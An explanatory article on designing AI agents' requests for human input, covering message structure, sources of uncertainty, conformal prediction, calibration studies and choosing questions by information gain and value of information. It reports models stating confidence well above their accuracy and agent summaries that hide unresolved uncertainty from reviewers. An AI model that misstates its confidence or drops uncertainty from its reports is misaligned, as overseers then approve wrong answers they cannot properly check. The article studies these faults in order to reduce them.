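# How an AI System Should Structure Its Requests for Human Input

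## What a request for human input is and what it contains

A request for human input is a message that an AI system sends to a person when it lacks a fact, a preference, or the authority it needs to continue. Robots send such requests, as do classifiers that are unable to decide on a label, but most of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The person who receives the request is the reviewer, who may be a user, a supervisor, an expert or someone paid to label data. Each request arises from a blocker, which is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the system cannot properly resolve alone. Each request also has an attention cost, which is the time and effort it takes from the reviewer, including the interruption.

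*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent building the checkout for an online shop. The shop has coupons and a loyalty discount, and the agent does not know whether a customer may combine them, so it stops and asks.

It could send the developer one line, "How should I proceed?" The developer would then have to open the thread, work out what the agent was doing, find the right passage in the specification, notice what is missing from it, and guess which of several possible doubts prompted the message. A fuller request does most of that work in advance. With some invented details for the shop, it might read:

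> What should a customer with both a coupon and the loyalty discount pay for a $100 basket? The specification gives $20 off for a coupon and 10% off for loyalty members, but it has no rule for an order with both. The tests cover each discount separately, and the agent found nothing in the issue history. The options are (a) $80, with only the larger discount applied; (b) $72, with both applied, coupon first; (c) $70, with both applied, loyalty discount first; or (d) something else. The answer affects the order total and the receipt. The agent is working on the address and payment pages in the meantime. If it gets no reply by 3 p.m., it will build (a), which takes one line to change later, and will flag the choice when it hands over the code.

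If the agent had asked only whether customers may combine the discounts, without giving the dollar amounts, the developer could have replied "yes" and the agent still would not know whether to charge $72 or $70.

### The parts of a request

The message above has five parts: context, uncertainty, question, answer options and default.

Context means the facts the reviewer needs to answer. In this example, those facts are what the specification and tests already settle and what depends on the missing rule. Without them, the developer either spends time reconstructing the situation or answers from memory and may have a different part of the checkout in mind. Sometimes the developer can't reconstruct the situation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) assumes a large company's code, spread over many repositories, where neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system.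 Jarmak argues that at that scale, the evidence a reviewer needs is absent unless the surrounding system records it.

In the statement of uncertainty, the system tells the reviewer exactly what it does not know and where it has already looked. Without this statement, the reviewer is likely to reply "check the spec". A failed search is worth reporting because it is evidence that the records don't hold the answer. Wang and colleagues model an agent searching records. In their case study, there is a 30% chance that the records hold the answer, and a search finds an answer that is there 80% of the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it fails, the chance that the records hold the answer falls, by Bayes' rule, from 30% to about 8% (0.06 / 0.76), and a second search has only about a 6% chance of success. A developer who reads that the agent has already searched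 the issue history therefore has little reason to send it back there.

The question tells the reviewer what to answer. A message that only reports a conflict between two documents contains no question, and a busy reader will take it for a status update. Packing several questions into one message is also a mistake, because the reviewer answers the easiest and the agent remains stuck on the rest.

Answer options are replies that the system can act on. An answer to an open question, like the "yes" above, can be clear to the developer but still not settle what the code should do. Options can also show the reviewer a distinction that had not come up before, in this case the order of the two discounts. The right answer may not be among them, so the list ends with "something else".

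The default is what the system will do if no answer arrives by a stated time. Without one, work can stop. In the example from Wang and colleagues, a second agent is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Both agents have paused to wait for the same person. If a request has no default, the reviewer also can't tell whether it is harmless to leave it unanswered.

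The most direct evidence on how much these parts matter to the people who answer comes from *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model graded the requests that agents sent to simulated customers. It graded whether the request made clear what the agent needed and why, asked for one thing, avoided jargon the user would have to decode, made any action it called for concrete, and was as short as clarity allowed. "How should I proceed?" would do well on brevity and poorly on most of the other criteria. Zhang and colleagues combined this grade with one for whether the question was worth asking at all, producing a single penalty score that was higher for worse requests. They then showed human annotators pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher penalty as the more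 effortful one 75% of the time. So the content of requests, and not just their number, affects the burden people perceive, though the combined score can't separate the effect of hard-to-read requests from that of needless questions.

The default has the least support. Zhang and colleagues do not include it among the five points they grade. Wang and colleagues leave acting on a guess out of their model, though they say that adding it would make the decision to ask a choice between preventing errors and repairing them. For the checkout agent, repairing an error takes one line of code before launch, but much more after a few thousand orders at the wrong price. A sensible default may therefore become too risky as the release approaches.

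### Four things a reviewer may have to supply

A system may need a missing fact, a preference, permission for an action, or a judgment of an output, and the request changes accordingly.

- For a missing fact, such as whether the shop's published loyalty terms already exclude coupons, the request should list the places the agent has searched, so that the reviewer can point to one it has missed.
- For a preference, such as which discount rule the shop wants, it should set out what each choice leads to, because no amount of searching will settle what somebody wants.
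- For permission, such as switching the new rule on for live customers, it should name the exact action and whether anyone can undo it, and the default should be to do nothing.
- For a judgment of an output, such as whether the finished checkout is fit to release, it should supply the work, the standard to judge it by and the choices that carried the most risk.

Jarmak describes how the last of these goes wrong. The tests pass and the reviewer looks over a short list of changes, but the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions or whether the tests covered the relevant behavior.

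Systems can easily mistake a fact for a preference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a customer with an item to exchange. An agent can look up whether a larger size is in stock, but finding one does not establish that the customer wants it. They count a question as valuable only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools cannot retrieve it, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. One agent in their paper uses its question to ask a user to confirm the only order on the account, which it could have identified without asking. Another uses its question to propose a replacement item, which only the user can approve. Confirmations and identity checks required by the task's rules do not count against the agent's interruption budget, a fixed limit on the number of optional questions per task.

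The coupon question shows that an agent can't always tell whether it needs a fact or a preference. Somebody in marketing may have settled the rule last year, in which case the agent is missing a fact. If nobody has, the agent needs a preference, and the developer may not be the person entitled to decide. A good request therefore allows the developer to refer the question to marketing.

In practice, people sort requests more coarsely. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running agents on several software projects and having them mark each thread's title with a colored dot: green for a code change ready for Groth's decision, yellow for "needs input", and red for stuck. Green means the agent needs a judgment of an output. Yellow could mean it needs a fact or a preference, and red doesn't show what would help. Groth has since dropped the dots, but the problem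 they addressed, too many threads for one person to keep in mind, is now common.

### One person, many agents

When one person worked with one chatbot, a poor request did little harm because the person had just read everything that led up to it. That situation is becoming less common. Wang and colleagues, who model how several agents should share one person's attention, point to two studies from 2026, each from a different leading AI company.

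The first concerns Codex, an OpenAI tool for handing coding and office work to agents, each in its own thread. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents each user had working at the same time during the week before June 11, 2026, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Among users outside OpenAI, 67.4% of those on organizational accounts and 63.9% of those on individual accounts never ran two at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no usage limits, so Johnston and colleagues treat them as a view of where things may be going rather than as a typical workplace.

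Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports two more of their figures in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, and the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

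The 80% figure could cover more than agents waiting for an answer, since an agent that has finished and has no new instructions is also waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Hochstein also relays the study's estimate that, at 250 words a minute, an employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read what their agents write in a week. It would take 43 hours in finance and accounting and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer in that position cannot have followed the thread behind each request, so the request has to include whatever context the answer requires.

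Requests can also fail to show how urgent they are. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares the agents to small children, one of whom announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with as much alarm as another who is bleeding from a cut finger. According to Hochstein, the agents cannot judge when to compete for attention because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing or trying to achieve. In response, some Anthropic staff have one agent triage the others' requests. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes heavy users elsewhere left "mentally fried" by supervising several fast-moving streams of work.

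A request can relieve some of this even if the agent knows nothing about the reviewer's day. Suppose the sales-report agent and the checkout agent both write to the developer at eleven o'clock. If they only ask how to proceed, the developer has no basis for choosing which to answer first. But if the sales-report agent says that its report is due at noon and can't go out without a time zone, and the checkout agent says that it can build address pages until three, the developer knows to answer the sales-report agent first.

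### Origins

Machines were asking people for input before language models existed. In active learning, a branch of machine learning developed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, the program chooses which examples a person should label, often the ones it is least sure about, so that it learns more from fewer labels. Its requests needed little structure because the person only had to say which class an item belonged to. Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for user interfaces took the person into account. He argued that software should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting against those of engaging the user. In 2002 Paul Scerri and two co-authors modeled agents that hand control to a person and can revise the handover, to allow for unpredictable response times. Research from around 2010 onward studied robots that ask bystanders for help. These requests are harder to make because a passer-by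 has not been following the task and may not know what the robot is trying to do. A developer who is running six agents and opens one of the threads for the first time in an hour is in a similar position.

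## Finding and stating what the system does not know

Suppose the checkout agent finds a conflict instead of a gap. The specification allows one discount per order, which makes the $100 basket cost $80, but an existing test checks for $72, the price with both discounts. The agent could tell the developer that it is 60% confident in $80, but the developer would then know only that something is wrong, not where to look. If the agent writes instead that the specification and the test conflict on whether discounts stack, the developer can open both, or may remember immediately that the test is out of date.

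The percentage is also hard to interpret. It might be the chance that the specification is current, that the agent has read it correctly, or that the finished code will work. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a single score merges kinds of doubt that call for different remedies. An agent that is unsure what a user meant should ask the user, while one whose search turned up too little should search again. Either agent might report a score of 60%. The score may help a system decide whether to ask, but it gives the reviewer almost no idea what question to answer.

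### Where the uncertainty comes from

A more useful statement starts from the source of the uncertainty, because the source determines what sort of answer will resolve it.

| Source | Example from the checkout | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The agent cannot find the shop's published loyalty terms | The fact, or directions to it |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Take 10% off the total" could mean the total before or after the coupon | The meaning its author intended |
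| Conflicting evidence | The specification gives $80 and the test expects $72 | A ruling on which one to follow |
| Unsettled preference | Nobody has decided whether discounts stack | A decision by someone entitled to make it |
| Lack of authority | The rule is clear, but the agent may not switch it on for live customers | Approval, refusal, or referral to someone who can approve |

An answer that resolves one source of uncertainty can be useless for another. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested a similar idea with groups who rated the similarity of word pairs or the toxicity of online comments. They measured separately how unsure each rater was about an item and how far the raters differed. Among the 10% of items that raters found most ambiguous, extra context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines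 that came out of discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. But when every item received extra context, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%. Matching the remedy to the problem helped mainly on the worst items, and the overall gain was not statistically significant once Chen and Zhang counted the items that needed no remedy. The lesson for a request is that more background will not settle a dispute between people who want different things.

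Unlike the other sources, lack of authority can arise when the agent has no doubt about the right answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that must ask for review because the refund credit it proposes is above a policy threshold. The draft standard requires systems to distinguish "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout, a failure and low confidence. If the agent reported low confidence instead, the reviewer might check its arithmetic and send the case back without authorizing the credit.

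### Sampling several solutions

Language models do not reliably identify what they are uncertain about on their own. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. One remedy is to have the model do the task several times and look for where the results differ. If three versions of a checkout program charge $80, $72 and $72 for the same basket, the price difference is worth asking about.

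ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, samples several programs from one requirement, runs them on the same inputs, and writes questions about differences in their outputs. Its weakness is that outputs also differ when one program has a bug, even if the requirement is clear. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four current models and found that on average only 17% of its questions matched one the benchmark listed as necessary.

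In Fang and colleagues' own method, the model first proposes many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that don't affect what the program must do. It also discards questions that the requirement already answers, but only if it can cite the passage that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs that assume the same answer agree on it, which makes a single bug less likely to cause a false alarm.

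For the checkout, the question might be whether discounts stack, with "only the larger applies" and "both apply, coupon first" as the two answers. A basket with only a coupon costs the same under either answer, so it doesn't distinguish them. A $100 basket with both discounts costs $80 under the first answer and $72 under the second, so the question is still worth asking, and the agent can show the developer that basket as a concrete example.

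On 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, this method found 38% of the necessary questions, and 45% of the questions it asked matched a necessary one. Simply prompting the models to ask when they needed to gave 19% and 42%. So the method finds about twice as many gaps without asking a higher proportion of needless questions, but it still misses most gaps. In a system built on GPT-5-mini, the proportion of useful questions fell from 36% to 26% when Fang and colleagues removed the check for answers already in the requirement.

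An agent writing a report can group its drafts by meaning, since it can't run them as programs. Shi and colleagues did this with 20 sampled answers to each of a set of research questions. Suppose that, of 20 answers about the basket, 10 give $80, 6 give $72 and 4 give $70. Their semantic entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It comes to about 1.5 bits, compared with zero if all 20 agreed. The entropy measures how uncertain the model is, but the groups are more useful in a request because they show which possibilities the model is considering.

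Sampling a model repeatedly cannot expose an assumption it makes every time. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) ran a language model 20 times with varied prompts in a robot planning experiment and found cases in which it never chose the right action. Adding models from other companies may help less than hoped. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies the same 41 questions about financial documents, and they tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.43, or 0.21 under a provisional regrading.

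### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, uses a language model's probabilities to decide when a robot should ask and which options it should offer. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these as the lettered options, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

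Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three options. The plastic bowl scores 0.48, the metal bowl 0.40, and "an option not listed here" 0.12. If calibration has set the cut-off at 0.25, both bowls are above it. Because more than one option is above the cut-off, the robot asks for a choice between them, in this case the plastic bowl or the metal bowl. If the scores had been 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, only one option would have been above the cut-off, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

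The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores into sets of options with a known reliability. The robot's developers collect past scenarios with known right answers and record the score the model gave each right answer. Say they have 400 scenarios and want the robot to succeed in 85% of cases. They multiply 401 by 0.85, round up to 341, and set the cut-off at the highest score that at least 341 of the 400 right answers reach. Ren and colleagues call the calibrated quantity q̂ and keep an option if it scores at least 1 − q̂, so a cut-off of 0.25 means that q̂ is 0.75.

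In a new scenario from the same population, the right option then has at least an 85% chance of remaining. If it is the only option left, the robot takes it, and if others remain, the person picks it. This simple version of the guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version that holds, with 99% confidence, for the particular set actually drawn.

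The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's scores being accurate. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards options D and E. It still met an 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the better model. So when the scores are poor, the reviewer has to answer more questions, but the user doesn't see more errors.

It does depend on several other assumptions:

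- New scenarios must resemble the calibration ones. A robot that moves from a kitchen to a workshop needs a new set, though labelling 400 single-step examples took only about an hour and a half.
- The person must answer correctly. Ren and colleagues did not model human error.
- The text given to the model must describe everything relevant, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. In the kitchen tests it chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

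The requests for help also took a lot of human attention. A robot arm sorting food to a person's taste, with a target success rate of 75%, succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

The models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2023 are out of date, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies behind the leading commercial models often withhold the probabilities that KnowNo needs. Conformal prediction works with any score, so a developer could instead use how often each option appears in repeated samples, as Ren and colleagues suggested, but an option that never appears would score zero. Coding agents raise a harder problem because each long task may be unlike the last, so there may be no population of similar cases to calibrate on.

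Even when KnowNo works, it identifies the possibilities but not the reason for the uncertainty. Both bowls might remain as options because the instruction was ambiguous or because the model lacks the information that metal is dangerous in a microwave. The person answering needs to know which reason applies.

### How a summary hides uncertainty

A system may notice an uncertainty early in a task and lose track of it before asking a human for input. Agents pass their work along as search queries, notes and intermediate answers, which record what the agent chose but not how close the choice was. A shaky decision then looks settled, and later steps rely on it more than they should, which Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering.

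The paper illustrates this with the question of where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent searches the web, finds results that mention both, and passes on a summary saying that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next agent has no reason to doubt that the answer is Germany. If it asked a person to confirm the birthplace, the person could look up Zimmer, find that he was born in Germany, and approve an answer that leaves out Howard. The summary omitted the uncertainty about which composer the question meant.

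A later check of the summary can't recover what the summary left out. Shi and colleagues imagine an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same query both times, so anyone who sees only the query can't tell the two cases apart.

One experiment measured how much information about a model's uncertainty survives in different kinds of message. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered questions using web search, and a second program tried to tell which answers were unstable. Given one stable and one unstable answer, the program ranked them correctly 62% of the time when it saw only the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 67% when it also saw a numerical uncertainty score, and 79% when it also saw a written description of the uncertainty. Data from inside the first model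 raised accuracy to 87%, but a human reviewer couldn't read that data. Among the forms a person could use, the description preserved much more information than the score, though the test involved only one small model and no human readers.

An agent should therefore record an unresolved question when it finds the evidence that raises it, and include that question in every later summary. The same applies to the triage agents that some Anthropic staff use to sort other agents' requests. If a triage agent shortens "the credits name two composers" to "confirm Germany", the reviewer saves a few seconds but doesn't learn about the two composers, the only point worth asking about.

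### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Recent models vary widely in calibration.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7% but settled nine, or 10.3%. It settled one of the 19 problems that it rated between 60% and 69%. Its ranking was still useful, since it settled 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The gap between its forecasts and its results is probably larger here than it would be in everyday work, because the problems were very hard and the model had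 picked them itself.

Confidence in answers already given is often more accurate. In Sánchez's tests on financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol reported confidence of 90 or more on all 123 of its answers when it had only the relevant files. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it reported 90 or more, its confidence averaged 94.5 and it was right 95% of the time. When the evidence was mixed in with irrelevant files, 72% of the wrong answers from all six models came with confidence of 80 or more. That share drops to about half under the provisional regrading, so the exact figure is unreliable, but confident errors were common under both gradings.

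ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Guessing among four options and admitting to 25% confidence earns 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing. Small models can be much worse: *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy for models that got only 16% to 29% of questions right on a hard ten-option test.

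Part of the problem is how models report confidence rather than what they have learned. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to that signal. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This steering requires access to the model's internals, which most people building agents on commercial models don't have.

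In a request, a system's stated confidence is better for choosing which items to check first than for telling a reviewer how likely an answer is to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that no system should call a percentage calibrated until someone has tested it on separate cases with known answers. Until then, the paper's proposed workflow describes the uncertainty in words.

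### Putting the uncertainty into words

Those words should cover what is undecided, between which possibilities, on what evidence, and what depends on it. For the conflict in the checkout, they might read:

> It is undecided whether one order can have both a coupon and the loyalty discount. A $100 basket would cost $72 with both and $80 with only one. The specification allows one discount per order, but the test for the order page checks for $72. The answer changes the order total and the receipt.

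The same pattern fits the other sources with small changes. When a preference is unsettled, the evidence is that the agent searched and found no decision. When the agent lacks authority, the evidence is the rule that reserves the decision for someone else.

Of the four parts, the evidence has the most experimental support, while the form as a whole rests on argument. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2026 study in which people found an explanation of a model's uncertainty more helpful than its verdict and a number alone. The paper's own experiment compared two ways of producing the explanation. One simply prompted a model to point out the passages behind its uncertainty. The other, CLUE, first used the model's attention weights to find passages that agreed or conflicted, then had the model explain its uncertainty in terms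 of them. Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims and put CLUE first for helpfulness 73% of the time, compared with 28% for simple prompting. They often disagreed, and the experiment measured what they preferred, not whether they checked facts more accurately.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the explanations gave the real reasons for the model's uncertainty. They inserted random words into the evidence, measured how much each word changed the uncertainty, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. With simple prompting, the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than words that made no difference. With CLUE, they mentioned influential words more often, though the link was still weak. An agent that is simply prompted to explain its uncertainty may therefore give a plausible reason that had little to do with it. Two programs that calculate different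 prices for the same basket are better evidence, because the developer can run them.

A clear statement of the conflict may also make the reviewer less careful. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people where an AI's answer was uncertain. When the display marked uncertainty in the relations within the answer, people followed fewer links, ran fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. Marking uncertainty in individual words made them agree with it more. Similarly, a developer who reads that the specification and the test disagree may decide which is right without opening either. That does little harm if the agent has read both correctly, but if it has misread the specification, there may be no conflict at all. The request should therefore quote the two lines that seem to disagree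 and link to each.

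## Choosing the question whose answer matters most

A system that has identified what it doesn't know may have more questions than a reviewer has time to answer. Suppose the checkout agent has two. It thinks there is an even chance that the coupon and the loyalty discount stack, and it is 95% sure that the receipt should show discounts in dollars rather than percentages. It could rank the questions by how much it would learn from the answers or by how much the answers would improve its decisions. The first ranking is easier to calculate, but only the second shows whether a question is worth the reviewer's time.

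### Measuring what an answer tells the system

The entropy formula used earlier for sampled answers, −Σ p log₂ p, works for any uncertainty if p is the probability the system assigns to each possibility. H(X) is the entropy of X, the unknown the system is trying to determine. The stacking question, at 50/50, has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. The receipt question, at 95/5, has only 0.29 bits, because the agent assigns its best guess a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong.

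Expected information gain is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards. With A for the reviewer's answer,

expected information gain = H(X) − H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the answers the reviewer might give.

If the developer knows the stacking rule for certain, the answer removes all the uncertainty and the gain is 1 bit. But the developer may be relying on a vague memory of a meeting. Suppose such answers are right 80% of the time. Whichever answer comes back, the agent should then be 80% confident in it, which leaves an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is only 0.28 bits. That is about as much as the agent would gain from a perfectly reliable answer to the receipt question (0.29 bits), which it had nearly settled already.

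### Questions people can answer

Some earlier methods for choosing questions took too little account of whether the person could answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what a user wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. In their example, a household robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. The question that looks most efficient is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half the possible speeds. But the user can't see any difference between the two movements, so the answer is close to a coin toss.

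The robot in this example uses volume removal, then a popular method, which picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate preferences. A question's score is 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the probability that the user will give answer a. With two options, the score peaks at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. A good question can reach this peak because half of the plausible users would firmly choose one movement and half the other. A question with two identical movements also reaches it, because the user then picks at random. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always gets the top score. They argue that the method worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to settle on a more informative one.

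Expected information gain doesn't have this flaw, for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. The total uncertainty about X and A together is the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains for someone who knows the first. Starting from either one gives the same total:

H(X) + H(A | X) = H(A) + H(X | A)

Moving one term to each side gives

H(X) − H(X | A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

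The left side is the expected information gain. On the right, H(A) is the system's uncertainty about what the reviewer will answer, and H(A | X) is the reviewer's own uncertainty when answering. So the best question is one whose answer the system can't predict but the reviewer can give with confidence. When the two options are identical, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. For the developer with the vague memory, the terms are 1 and 0.72, which again gives 0.28 bits.

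For the plate, the robot could instead ask the user to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second. The midpoint is still 5, so a correct answer rules out the same half of the range. But if users pick the option nearer their ideal 55% of the time with the earlier pair and 90% of the time with this one, the earlier question yields 0.007 bits of information and this one yields 0.53.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 randomly generated sets of preferences. With information gain, the system learned the preferences faster in all four tasks. It also received fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The researchers then tested both methods with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order.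 People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. The groups were small, and participants first ranked the task's features to encourage consistent answers, so users without that preparation may be harder to learn from.

An agent can use the same result to improve a request, either by rewording the question or by choosing a different reviewer. A developer may hesitate over whether "pricing rules compose multiplicatively" but know at once whether a $100 basket should cost $72 or $80, though both questions separate the same two possibilities. If the developer is half guessing and someone in marketing wrote the rule, the same question yields 0.28 bits from the developer and a full bit from the person in marketing. Both changes depend on a realistic estimate of how reliable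 each person is, which Bıyık and colleagues name as the main limit of their method.

They also derived a rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's expected gain and stops as soon as the result is negative for every question. Looking further ahead would not change the decision, because the robot learns less from each question, on average, as it learns more overall, so if no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions will be.

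That proof holds for benefits measured in bits. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a question that doesn't help with the current decision may still be worth asking because it makes another question possible. For example, finding out who sets the shop's discount policy changes no code, but it tells the agent where to send its next question. The rule also requires measuring a question's burden in bits, and there is no obvious way to convert two minutes of a developer's time into bits.

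### What a wrong guess costs

The remedy is to measure the benefit of a question in the same units as the burden of asking it. Suppose the checkout goes live tonight. If the agent guesses wrong about stacking, somebody will spend four hours refunding customers and correcting receipts, whereas a wrong guess about the receipt format will take 12 minutes to fix.

| | Do the discounts stack? | Dollars or percentages on the receipt? |
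|---|---|---|
| Agent's odds | 50/50 | 95/5 |
| Reliability of the answer | 80% | 100% |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| Expected cost without asking | 2 hours | 36 seconds |
| Expected cost after asking | 48 minutes | 0 |
| Expected saving | 1.2 hours | 36 seconds |

The stacking and receipt questions provide almost the same amount of information in bits, but the stacking question saves 120 times as much time. If an interruption takes two minutes of the developer's time, the stacking question is clearly worth asking, while the receipt question would waste more time than it saves.

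The expected saving in the last row is the value of information, measured before the cost of asking. In general, it is how well the system expects to do if it decides after hearing the answer, minus how well it expects to do if it decides now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it in two steps. Let b(θ) be the probability the system gives to possibility θ, and U(θ, a) how good action a would be if θ were true. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

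V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q has possible answers y, each with probability p(y), and each would change the system's beliefs from b to some b_y. The value of the question is then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The system should ask a question when its value outweighs the attention it requires. If the number of questions is limited, its value should also exceed that of the questions it would displace. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

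An answer has value only if it could change what the system does. Suppose the developer is only 80% reliable on the receipt format too. The answer would still carry about 0.06 bits of information. But even if the developer said "percentages", the chance that percentages are right would rise only from 5% to 17%, so the agent would print dollars either way and asking would have no value.

The value of an answer also changes with the stage of the work, while the number of bits it provides stays the same. A week before launch, a wrong guess about stacking might take five minutes to fix, so the developer's 80%-reliable answer saves a minute and a half on average. A two-minute interruption would outweigh that saving, so the agent should send the question only when the interruption would take less than a minute and a half. The two measures agree when the system's whole job is to report probabilities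 and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, but few agents have that job.

### Where agents get the numbers

The odds and repair times in the checkout example are invented. A real agent has to estimate them, along with what the reviewer is likely to answer.

An early approach was to learn from questions that people had already asked. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected about 77,000 posts from three technical help sites, each with a clarifying question from another user and its answer. They trained a neural network to rank questions by how useful the expected answer would be. On 500 posts that experts had judged, the network did significantly better than the baselines. Their inspiration was the "expected value of perfect information", which treats every answer as correct and so doesn't account for a developer who answers from a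 vague memory.

Dong and colleagues instead take the estimates from a language model as it works. The agent starts with a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases that a patient might have, and the model gives each a probability. For each candidate question, the model predicts how likely each answer is, then re-estimates the probabilities as though it had received that answer. The agent uses these numbers to calculate the question's value and subtracts a penalty for asking it. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. All the questions are yes/no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of possible answers small enough to work through.

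The tests covered guessing animals, diagnosing patients, choosing flights and shopping from vague instructions. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With the same penalty per question, the agent rightly kept asking about a patient for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped, because the stakes were higher.

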